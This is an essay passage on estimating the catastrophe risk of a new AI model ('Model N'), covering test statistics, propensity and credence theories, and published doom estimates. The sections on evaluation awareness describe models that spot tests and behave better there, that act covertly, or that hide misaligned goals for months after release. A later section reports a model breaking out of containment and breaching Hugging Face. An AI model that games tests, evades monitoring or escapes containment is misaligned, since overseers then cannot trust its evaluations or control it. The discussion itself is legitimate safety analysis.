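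Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set. Model N's step from a million runs to a billion is also a factor of a thousand, but their largest simulated deployment had only 500,000 queries. The method also needs a score for near misses. Researchers can calculate the probability that a model produces a particular harmful sentence, but it is much harder to measure how close a model came to sabotaging a research project.

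*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a successor paper, found a more basic weakness when it tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured risk as the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, in one of the worse examples by a factor of about 60.

A forecast can fail like this when the test set is missing a rare type of input. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure, a million test prompts have about a 1% chance of including one, while a billion deployment prompts would include about ten. If the test set includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in two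 artificial settings, but in their example with real toxic prompts the median factor was 3.3.

Other researchers make rare failures more common and then correct their estimates for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing that testing one answer per request misses many failures. The single most likely response from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

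Their shortcut is to alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by how probable it would have been in the original. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ for a given request. That is very useful for ordinary misuse, but 10⁻¹² is a hundred million times smaller. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

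### Runs that are neither independent nor typical

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the developer's million runs consist of 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the task almost entirely determines whether Model N fails. The developer then has about 1,000 independent observations, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

More failure-free tests can reduce the confidence an assessor can justify in a system if the test results may not be independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor allows for some chance that failures cluster, the confidence they can justify first rises with each failure-free test and later falls, because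 a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed.

This decline doesn't occur if there is some chance that the system is perfect, but confidence still has an upper limit. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 10% probability that failures cluster, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 87.5%, however many failure-free runs follow.

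The calculations also assume the tests are a random sample of deployment. Model N's tests can't be, because people will find new uses for the new capability. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how much value evidence can lose when conditions change. In a conservative Bayesian model of self-driving cars, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting counted for only about 120 in another, even though the second setting had fewer dangerous situations.

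OpenAI tries to reduce this gap by testing models on prompts that resemble real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this gives estimates of how common a behaviour is, but they lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. More realistic prompts would also miss a failure that depends on something no test contains. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

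### Tests that the model recognises

A model could also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Recent models are quite good at noticing this. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, so given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time. On some benchmarks, three leading models gave an average probability above 83% that the transcript was a test.

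Those models had been asked to look for tests. A model at work may not consider whether it is being tested, or may notice a test and behave no differently. But there is some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing this reasoning could increase such actions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

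Developers can check for unrealistic tests by counting how often a model mentions that it is in a test. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam's rate in safety tests with its rate in real use and found them similar, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. This check is useful, but as the report acknowledges, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

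If a model recognises some of its tests, fewer of the runs are informative. Suppose Model N recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100,000 of its million runs show how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, so the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the developer has no informative runs, just as it has no earlier models at that level. The developer doesn't know which of these cases applies.

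More testing of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 1% chance that Model N behaves well whenever it might be in a test but would cause the harm event in deployment. Such a model would pass every test it recognised, just as a safe model would. If it recognised them all, the critic's estimate should still be 1% after a million or even three trillion clean runs.

Even a clean record in real use might not show that a model is safe. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release to avoid being caught. It considered this very unlikely for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, because they were too poor at hiding their goals to go that long without a slip. That reasoning depends on the limits of those models' abilities, so it becomes less reassuring as models get better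 at hiding their goals.

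## Propensity: a physical chance in the single case

Counting test runs shows how Model N behaved in tests, and counting past models shows how other models behaved. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a kind of probability that could belong to a single event even if nobody had counted anything. For example, a certain radium atom might have a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years. This seems to be a fact about that atom, regardless of what anyone knows about it or what other atoms do.

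Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, interpreted such a probability as a propensity, meaning the strength with which a physical situation tends to produce an outcome. He compared propensities to Newton's forces, which people can't see but can infer from the accelerations they produce. Similarly, people can infer a propensity from the frequencies it produces. Popper thought that events too rare to produce a frequency could still have a propensity. If so, Model N can have a probability of catastrophe even though no earlier model reached its capability level, but that probability is harder to estimate.

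*Propensity Theories* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) explains an argument for this view that Popper published in 1959. Someone tosses two coins in turn, a fair one and one weighted towards tails, and uses the weighted coin for the tenth toss. That toss belongs both to the series of all the tosses and to the series of the weighted coin's tosses, in which heads is rarer. Almost everyone would take the probability of heads on the tenth toss from the weighted coin's series, because the tosses in it share the physical conditions that matter. Popper concluded that frequentists already rely on physical conditions to choose their reference class, so they should attach the probability to those conditions. The conditions exist even if someone tosses the weighted coin only once.

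The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea in 1910, but he thought of the tendency as a property of the die, while Popper thought it belonged to the whole arrangement for throwing it. For Model N, the whole arrangement would include the users, filters and monitoring as well as the weights, so changing a filter could change the propensity without changing the model.

### One trial or a long series

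In single-case theories, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Popper moved to this view in later work, and the philosophers David Miller and James Fetzer developed their own versions. Donald Gillies's *Varieties of propensity* (2000) argues instead for a long-run theory, in which a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions.

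The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that single-case theories and Popper's early theory describe tendencies of very different strengths. In a single-case theory, a fair die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land on three, whereas in Popper's early theory it has an extremely strong tendency to land on three in about a sixth of a long series of throws.

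Gillies prefers the long-run theory because it is easier to test. Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, agrees that no series of tosses could conclusively refute the claim that a coin has a single-case propensity of one-half to land heads. But Gillies also needs a rule for deciding when a finite series counts against a claim, so the difference in testability may be smaller than it looks.

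The long-run theory also brings back some of the problems of frequentism, including having to choose which conditions repetitions must share. Gillies treats single-case probabilities as subjective, so on this view Model N's first year in use has a propensity only as one instance of a repeatable type of deployment. That makes the theory less useful for a developer with one model to release.

AI evaluators also use the word "propensity", but they mean how often a model acts in a certain way when it has the opportunity. If a model could sabotage code in 1,000 tasks and does so in three, its "propensity" is 0.3%. This is a frequency over a chosen set of tasks, so "behavioural tendency" is a less confusing name for it. A behavioural tendency can be evidence of a propensity in the philosophical sense, as a hundred tosses are evidence of a coin's bias. But Model N could have a behavioural tendency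 of zero in its tests and still have a propensity, in the philosophical sense, to cause harm in deployment.

### Training runs and finished models

Chance enters both when a developer trains a model and when people use it, so those are the two obvious places to look for Model N's propensity.

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order. A number called a seed determines these choices, so rerunning the training with another seed would produce a somewhat different model. One can therefore ask how often a rerun would produce a dangerous model. The finished model also typically generates its answers with some randomness, so one can separately ask how often this particular model would act harmfully.

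The answers can differ enormously. Suppose that 1% of training runs under process A yield a model that fails every time someone uses it, and that the other 99% yield a model that never fails. Process B always yields a model that fails 1% of the time. The probability that a new model fails on its first use is the share of training runs that yield a faulty model, multiplied by that model's failure rate. This is 0.01 × 1 for process A and 1 × 0.01 for process B, or 1% in both cases. After the first use, the processes look very different:

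| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first use fails | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that the next use fails, after 100 clean uses | 0 | 1% |

If models behave the same way in tests as in real use, a single clean test is enough to show that a model from process A is safe, but even a long clean record wouldn't make a model from process B any safer.

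Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, makes a similar distinction about a medicine. A psychiatrist tells patients taking Prozac that they have a 30–50% probability of developing a sexual problem. This could mean that the drug has a 30–50% chance of triggering the problem in each patient, or that three to five patients in ten have a mechanism that the drug always triggers and the rest don't. In the second case, each patient's own chance is either 0 or 1, not 30–50%. As Vranas notes, the share of patients affected doesn't by itself show which of these is true.

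The distinction would affect how Model N's developer manages risk, even if the first-year risk was 1 in 10,000 either way. If one training run in 10,000 yields a model that is certain to cause the harm event within a year, and the rest yield harmless models, using the same model for ten years carries a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If every training run yields a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the ten-year total is about 1 in 1,000. In the first case, the risk grows with the number of models trained, so the developer should examine each new model carefully. In the second, it grows with use, so limiting use would help more.

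Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, describes a common view that the chance of a past event is always 0 or 1. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads before the toss, but not once it has landed. Likewise, the training process may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, but training is over by the day of release, and it either has produced one or hasn't. The remaining uncertainty about Model N's kind is a matter of belief. Only the finished model in its deployment still has a propensity to cause harm in the coming year.

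### Humphreys' paradox

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that single-case propensities can't be ordinary probabilities, because ordinary probabilities can be reversed and propensities can't. If there is a probability of *D* given *C*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *C* given *D*:

P(*C* | *D*) = P(*D* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*D*).

Humphreys uses the example of influenza in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. Exposure to a sick person gives someone a propensity to catch influenza, but it is odd to say that catching it gives them a propensity to have been exposed earlier.

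A simple example shows the problem. Suppose that 1% of training runs yield a dangerous model. A dangerous model fails a certain test half the time, and a harmless one fails it 1% of the time. The overall chance of failure is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.49%. If a model fails, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.005 / 0.0149, or about 34%, that it is dangerous. But the test happens after training, so it can't change how strongly the training process tended to produce a dangerous model. That propensity, given the failed test, should still be 1%, so it can't be the 34% that Bayes' theorem gives.

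Humphreys's original version involved a photon that may or may not hit a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the photon hit the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. But before either event, its propensity to hit the mirror was less than 1, and on Humphreys's principle later events cannot change that propensity.

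Miller and the philosopher Christopher McCurdy reply that a conditional propensity belongs to the situation at the start. In Miller's version, it is the propensity of the world to develop into one in which the first event happens, given that it develops into one in which the second happens. The 34% is then acceptable because it describes how the training process and the test tend to produce dangerous models and failed tests together, which doesn't require the test to influence the past. Humphreys objects that this keeps the mathematics but gives up what made propensities interesting, since the conditional propensity no longer describes what one event tends to bring about.

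Suárez avoids the conflict by assigning probabilities only to the outcomes of a set-up, not to the set-up itself. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, but landing heads doesn't give the coin a chance of being fair. Similarly, a finished model can have some chance of failing a test without the failure giving it a chance of being dangerous. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* also defines probabilities relative to a set-up, and allows ordinary conditional probabilities between the outcomes of that set-up.

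Other replies change the mathematics. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, accepts that different axioms can solve the paradox if no propensities work backwards in time, but argues that the paradox is a special case of a broader problem. Even those axioms sometimes require a conditional probability between two events that have no tendency to produce each other. The philosophers Anjum and Mumford accept that propensities are not probabilities, but *Propensities Without Magnitudes* (2026) objects that their account leaves no clear link between the two.

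If Humphreys is right, the probability that Model N is dangerous given its test results can't be a propensity, because it is an inference from later events to an earlier one. This matters because developers base their ratings largely on test results. A developer can avoid part of this problem by treating training, testing and release as one set-up. Popper did something similar with dice. The probability of a two is 1/6 if every throw counts and 1/3 if the experimenter ignores odd numbers, and he regarded these as two experimental arrangements, each with its own propensity.

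In the example above, suppose the developer tests each model once and releases it only if it passes. About 98.5% of all training runs yield a model that passes, and 0.5% of all runs yield a dangerous model that passes, so the chance that a released model is dangerous is about 0.5%, half the chance without the test. This is a forward-looking chance of the kind Popper wanted. But calculating it requires knowing how often dangerous models fail the test, which nobody can measure for a kind of model that nobody has seen.

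### Determinism and fixed seeds

If the developer reran the training with the same data, code and seed, it would get the same model, provided the hardware added no variation. Fixing the seed for the model's answers would make those repeatable too. Each outcome would then be certain or impossible, so any probability in between would seem to describe only what people don't know.

The same objection applies to coins, and Popper answered it with two ways of tossing a penny. In one, a machine drops the penny on a cushion when someone presses a button, and pressing it in a special way may always give heads. In the other, the penny rolls over a rough surface and falls into a beaker. The surface randomises the penny's motion, and Popper counted this randomising as part of the set-up. Even if someone could measure the motion fast enough to predict every result, the set-up would still produce heads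 about half the time, so its propensity to produce heads would be one-half.

Drawing the seed at random plays the same role as the rough surface. If the seed is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and the chance of a dangerous model is the share of them that would yield one. That share is definite even if the developer trains only one model. This answers the objection well, but only if the developer draws the seed at random, since a developer that always used the seed 42 would be running something closer to the button machine.

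There is also a physical explanation of why a coin's chance of heads is one-half. In a simple model that Mayo-Wilson describes, the result depends only on how fast the coin spins. The speeds that give heads and those that give tails alternate in narrow bands of equal width, so almost any smooth spread of speeds produces heads about half the time, and it matters little who tosses the coin. It's hard to see an equivalent for Model N, because the risk of a catastrophe could depend heavily on who uses the model and what they ask.

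The philosopher Luke Glynn allows chances to depend on the level of description. A child can have a one-half chance of inheriting a gene even if the physics of every particle is deterministic. Suárez is convinced that this reconciles chance with determinism, but doubts that sciences always divide neatly into levels. AI training has no agreed levels of description. A training run might have a 1% chance of yielding a dangerous model when described by its method, but a chance of 0 or 1 when described by its exact seed.

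### What a rerun would repeat

A rerun of Model N's training could change only the random seed, or it could also use newly collected data or a new team that made all the design decisions again. Perhaps one rerun in 10,000 would yield a dangerous model if only the seed changed, and one in 100 if the team's decisions changed too. Hájek's argument that propensity theories have their own reference class problem applies here, since Model N's training is an instance of both set-ups.

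A propensity theorist can reply that this dependence is no more of a problem than it is for speed, which also depends on what it is measured against. The purpose of the estimate often determines which set-up to use. A developer deciding whether to train several more models with the same method needs the figure for new seeds. A regulator considering what would happen if other companies copied the method should allow for different teams and data, and so use the higher figure.

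Popper's later theory assigns the propensity to the whole physical situation, but this does not avoid the choice. The whole situation includes the seed, every user and the state of the world on the day of release, so it will never occur again. The more fully the set-up describes Model N's actual circumstances, the less anyone can learn about its propensity by repeating it.

### Repeating the training of small models

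The developer trains Model N only once. If the process had any chance between 0 and 1 of producing a dangerous model, either result was possible, so the result is little evidence of how large the chance was. Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are metaphysical for this sort of reason. Some critics go further and compare these claims to the explanation, given by a doctor in Molière, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* argues that nobody can say what kind of tendency a propensity is without mentioning probabilities, so propensities are a poor explanation of what probabilities are.

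This objection is stronger against propensity as a definition than as a working hypothesis. Physicists can investigate a force without first defining it in other terms, and they can often learn about a coin's bias from how its weight is distributed. A developer could likewise examine how it trained Model N and how the model works inside. It could also repeat the training many times on models small enough to make this affordable.

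*PolyPythias* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers used Pythia, a set of small language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, or weights. They trained nine new models of each size, each with a different seed that set the starting weights and the order of the data. With the five existing models, this made 50 training runs, ten at each size. They compared how the models performed on tasks, how they represented language internally, and what phases they went through during training.

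The training runs were highly consistent across sizes and seeds, with some outliers. This consistency is mildly reassuring, because if small changes in the starting weights routinely produced completely different models, one safe run would be very little evidence that the next would be safe. But a safety estimate depends mostly on the outliers, and ten runs would probably miss rare ones. If one seed in 100 produced an outlier, ten runs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and 50 runs about a 40% chance.

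The rule of three applies to training runs as well as test runs. If ten seeds produced ten harmless models, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds that produce dangerous models would be about 26%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless models and a reliable way to tell they were harmless. That could be possible for tiny models, but hardly for models as large as Model N.

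*PolyPythias* also didn't measure sabotage or willingness to help build weapons, and its models would be too small to do either in any serious form. Its runs covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the results of this stage might vary between seeds more or less than those of pre-training. Repeating only the later stage on one pre-trained model would take less compute and would better test whether good behaviour is partly luck, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that appears only with Model N's capabilities.

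### The patient and the population

Doctors have a similar problem when they apply the results of a large study to one patient. Fuller and Devanesan's dispute uses the example of a population in which 3% of people had a heart attack within ten years. Fuller pointed out that the risk in common subgroups varies from less than 1% to more than 50%, so 3% may be a poor estimate of a particular patient's propensity. If determinism is true, each patient's propensity may even be 0 or 1. Fuller therefore preferred to call the 3% a credence, which a doctor can reasonably hold if the study is all the doctor knows.

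Devanesan thought this change of label missed the hard part, and argued that evidence should shape people's credences because they can learn about propensities from it, and propensities are what credences are supposed to track. A hundred throws of one die are a good guide to the next throw because the conditions stay the same. But patients differ in ways that affect their hearts, so a doctor needs some understanding of causes to know which differences matter.

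A developer could follow Fuller and present the 1 in 10,000 figure for Model N as its own degree of belief, which would at least avoid suggesting that anyone had measured it. Devanesan's view explains disagreement better. A critic who puts the risk at 1 in 10 means that the developer is wrong about how dangerous Model N is, and isn't just reporting a different degree of belief. But two people can disagree about a propensity even if neither has a good way to measure it.

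Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. The doctor knows what each drug does separately but has no evidence about how they interact. Devanesan concludes that the doctor cannot rationally adopt any credence. Model N's developer is in much the same position if it knows how its safety training affected weaker models but not how that training interacts with the new capability. Devanesan's conclusion seems too strict in both cases, because the doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the second drug, and the developer whether to release the model.

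## Credence: a degree of belief about one model

A developer that can't measure Model N's propensity to cause harm can still have an opinion about it, and a credence measures how firmly the developer holds that opinion. A credence can apply to a single case because people don't need earlier cases or reruns to be fairly sure of something. For example, a juror can be 90% sure that a defendant is guilty of a crime that happened only once.

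The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined credences through bets. If the developer's credence in the harm event is 1 in 10,000, it thinks $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10,000 if the event happens, and it would sell the ticket at that price as readily as buy it. Actual bets are an imperfect measure, because people may refuse to bet and some prizes are useless to the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet during the August 1999 solar eclipse that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. One way around these problems is to ask what price a person considers fair, whether or not they would bet.

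### Coherence and evidence

Subjective Bayesians mainly require credences to be coherent, which means that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose that catastrophes through sabotage and through misuse can't both happen, and the developer gives a 1% probability to the first, 1% to the second, and 1% to either. A bettor could buy a ticket from the developer for $1 that pays $100 if either happens, and sell the developer two tickets for $1 each, one that pays $100 for sabotage and one that pays $100 for misuse. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, so the developer is certain to lose $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and coherent credences don't allow one.

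Subjective Bayesians also hold that when people learn something new, their credence in a hypothesis should become the credence they previously had in it on the assumption that the new information was true.

These requirements let people start with almost any credence. Some subjectivists add that every real possibility must get a credence above zero, since no evidence could raise a credence of zero. This added rule would at least exclude the value of zero that Reichenbach's rule gave for Model N.

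On evidential accounts, the evidence limits what a person may reasonably believe. The philosopher Timothy Williamson points out that evidence can count strongly against a hypothesis even if everyone is irrationally certain of it. The probability of a hypothesis on the evidence is therefore distinct from how strongly anyone believes it. On the strictest version, a body of evidence permits exactly one credence in each hypothesis.

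Published risk reports make more sense on an evidential account, which requires a credence to be supported by evidence. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a rating of "very low", and that complaint would be irrelevant if the rating only had to be coherent with the company's other opinions.

But evidential accounts need a starting point too. Williamson assumes that hypotheses have some initial plausibility before anyone investigates them, and rejects demands for a procedure to measure it. Treating all possibilities as equally likely gives probabilities that depend on how the possibilities are described, which is also a weakness of the classical interpretation. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

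Under Laplace's assumption that all failure rates per run are equally likely, Model N has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of meeting the yearly risk limit of 1 in 10,000. If we instead assume that all values of the yearly risk are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), accepted both credences and physical chances and proposed a rule to connect them. Let *A* be an outcome, *X* the proposition that the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E* any other admissible evidence. For any reasonable initial credence function *C*,

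*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*.

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. This is true even if the coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided the person is still sure about the chance. Those tosses are relevant only because of what they reveal about the chance. Lewis called evidence inadmissible if it bears on the outcome more directly, like the word of a witness who saw the coin land.

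By "chance" Lewis meant a single-case propensity, so the principle would give the developer exactly the right credence if it knew Model N's propensity to cause the harm event. When the chance is unknown, the principle implies a weighted average. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be

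0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 62%.

Suppose Model N's developer is 90% confident that the yearly chance of the harm event is 1 in a million, 9% confident that it is 1 in 1,000, and 1% confident that it is 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 900, well above the limit of 1 in 10,000. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the last hypothesis. If the developer moved the 1% from that hypothesis to the first, the average would fall to about 1 in 11,000 and the model would pass.

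The principle doesn't help the developer decide whether to give the last hypothesis a credence of 1%, 0.1% or zero. Lewis assumed that people can tell reasonable initial credences from unreasonable ones, but didn't try to explain the difference.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

If nothing determines these weights, the final figure may be arbitrary. The researchers Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail.

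An inductive estimate relies on past cases, and they think nothing can be learned from past extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the world works, which astronomers have for asteroids but nobody has for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how impact frequency depends on size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen.

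That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's judgement still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that relying on judgement only lets forecasters avoid explaining themselves.

A good track record wouldn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse, and under another about a trillion. Someone who routinely mistakes one-in-a-million risks for 1% risks could therefore have an excellent record. This is a strong argument against relying on track records for a rating like "very low", because the useful distinctions are all among small probabilities.

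Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities for unique events to restrict people's freedom, but they don't object to such probabilities in principle. They accept that these forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Model N's developer is a company, but releasing the model would expose many people to a risk they never agreed to. The developer therefore seems to owe them at least as much of an explanation as a government would.

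The usual reply is that a developer's decision implies a probability even if the developer refuses to give one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. Suppose the developer thinks a year of using Model N would do as much good as saving 100 lives, and that the harm event would kill 10,000 people. If it cares only about the expected number of lives, it should release the model only if the probability of the event is below 1%. A developer that releases the model without giving a figure is acting as if the probability were below 1%.

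This reply shows that the developer has to weigh the risk, but not that any particular weight is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work reasonably well across a range of estimates, and releasing a model in stages is arguably such a policy. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event.

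Another response is to put more work into the estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and costs. The paper's precedent is an American programme in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. However, the question quoted from that programme covers only the losses if the bomb goes off, not the probability that it will, and for Model N the probability is harder to estimate.

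Their proposal does address a gap in many estimates, which leave out harms that nobody has thought of yet. They argue that nobody can give such an event a probability. The developer can partly avoid this problem by defining the harm event by its result, as Model N's developer does with 1,000 deaths, so that unforeseen routes also count. The developer still has to guess how much probability to add for those routes.

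### Published estimates and what they measure

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe vary widely, partly because they refer to different events and periods. The figures below come from three sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from a panel of experts and four leading AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same institute's 2022 tournament, which included "superforecasters", people with training in forecasting. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

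| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2050 | 2% |
| Four AI models, median, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.47% |
| Four AI models, median, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2050 | 6% |
| AI experts, median, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
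| Superforecasters, median, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

Amodei's 25% can't be compared directly with the experts' 0.3%, because an outcome could be really, really bad without killing 800 million people, and it could happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, which is more specific than the words Axios quotes. The interviewer had asked for Amodei's "p(doom)", which usually means the probability that AI destroys humanity, and Amodei replied, "I really hate that term".

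Definitions also explain much of the difference between one group of experts' 0.3% and another group's higher estimates. In a survey of 272 experts covered by Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. This survey counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

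Some of the disagreement remains even when the question is the same. In 2022, the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

None of these figures is a probability for one model. The panel's 0.3% isn't even an upper limit for Model N, because it refers to an event that kills 800 million people, and one that kills 1,000 could be more likely.

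### Rival frameworks and uneventful data

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, tries to explain why disagreements like these persist. It calls a probability "canonical" if the available evidence would lead all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same figure. The probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers can learn a lot about the risk from routine observations of orbits, without waiting for an impact.

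The author argues that AI catastrophe is different, and illustrates this with two frameworks loosely based on a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky responded with a parable comparing it to an approaching asteroid. Catastrophe is a simple, natural prediction in one framework and a complicated one in the other, so people who use them start with different probabilities, and another year without a catastrophe is consistent with both frameworks.

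Bayes' theorem shows why this matters. It can be written as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If both frameworks predict an uneventful year equally well, the ratio is 1 and nobody has a reason to change their mind.

Suppose an optimist's credence that Model N is dangerous (would cause the harm event if released) is 1%, and a pessimist's is 30%. Their starting odds are 1 to 99 and 3 to 7. The table shows their credences after test results with different likelihood ratios.

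| Likelihood ratio | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely from a dangerous model) | 1% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 29.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.04% |

In every row, the pessimist's odds are about 42 times the optimist's, because evidence that both interpret in the same way doesn't change that ratio. But strong evidence of safety can make both credences so low that the difference stops mattering. To get below 1 in 10,000, the optimist needs evidence about 100 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, while the pessimist needs evidence about 4,300 times as likely.

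The post's second argument is about defining the event. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite simulation of the future can establish that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Model N's harm event avoids this problem because people can count deaths over a year.

The first argument applies to Model N only if the evidence is uninformative, and the author overstates how uninformative it is. The post claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting probabilities unchanged. But if a framework gave catastrophe a 1% chance each year, the probability of a thousand safe years would be about 1 in 23,000, so observing them should raise serious doubts about the framework. Safe years are uninformative only about theories that predict them, such as the theory that AI is harmless until it reaches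 a certain capability level, and that possibility is one of the main worries about Model N.

The record also includes an incident that wasn't a catastrophe but could be evidence about the risk of one. Axios reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist start with credences of 1% and 30% that current methods will produce a dangerous model at the next level. If they agree that such an incident is three times as likely when current methods will produce a dangerous model as when they won't, their credences should rise to about 3% and 56%.

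The two sides may not agree, and the post gives a good explanation of why. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. People using one framework would conclude that AI abilities are outrunning human control and raise their estimate of the risk, while people using the other would expect the warning to lead governments to regulate AI in time and lower theirs. More evidence of this kind could widen the disagreement.

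This argument is more convincing than the one about quiet years, but the two fit poorly together. An event that changes both sides' estimates of the risk is informative about the risk, even if it doesn't show which framework is right. The frameworks also lead to different predictions about what will happen next. If one side expects the security flaws to bring about effective regulation, people can check a few years later whether they did.

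### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

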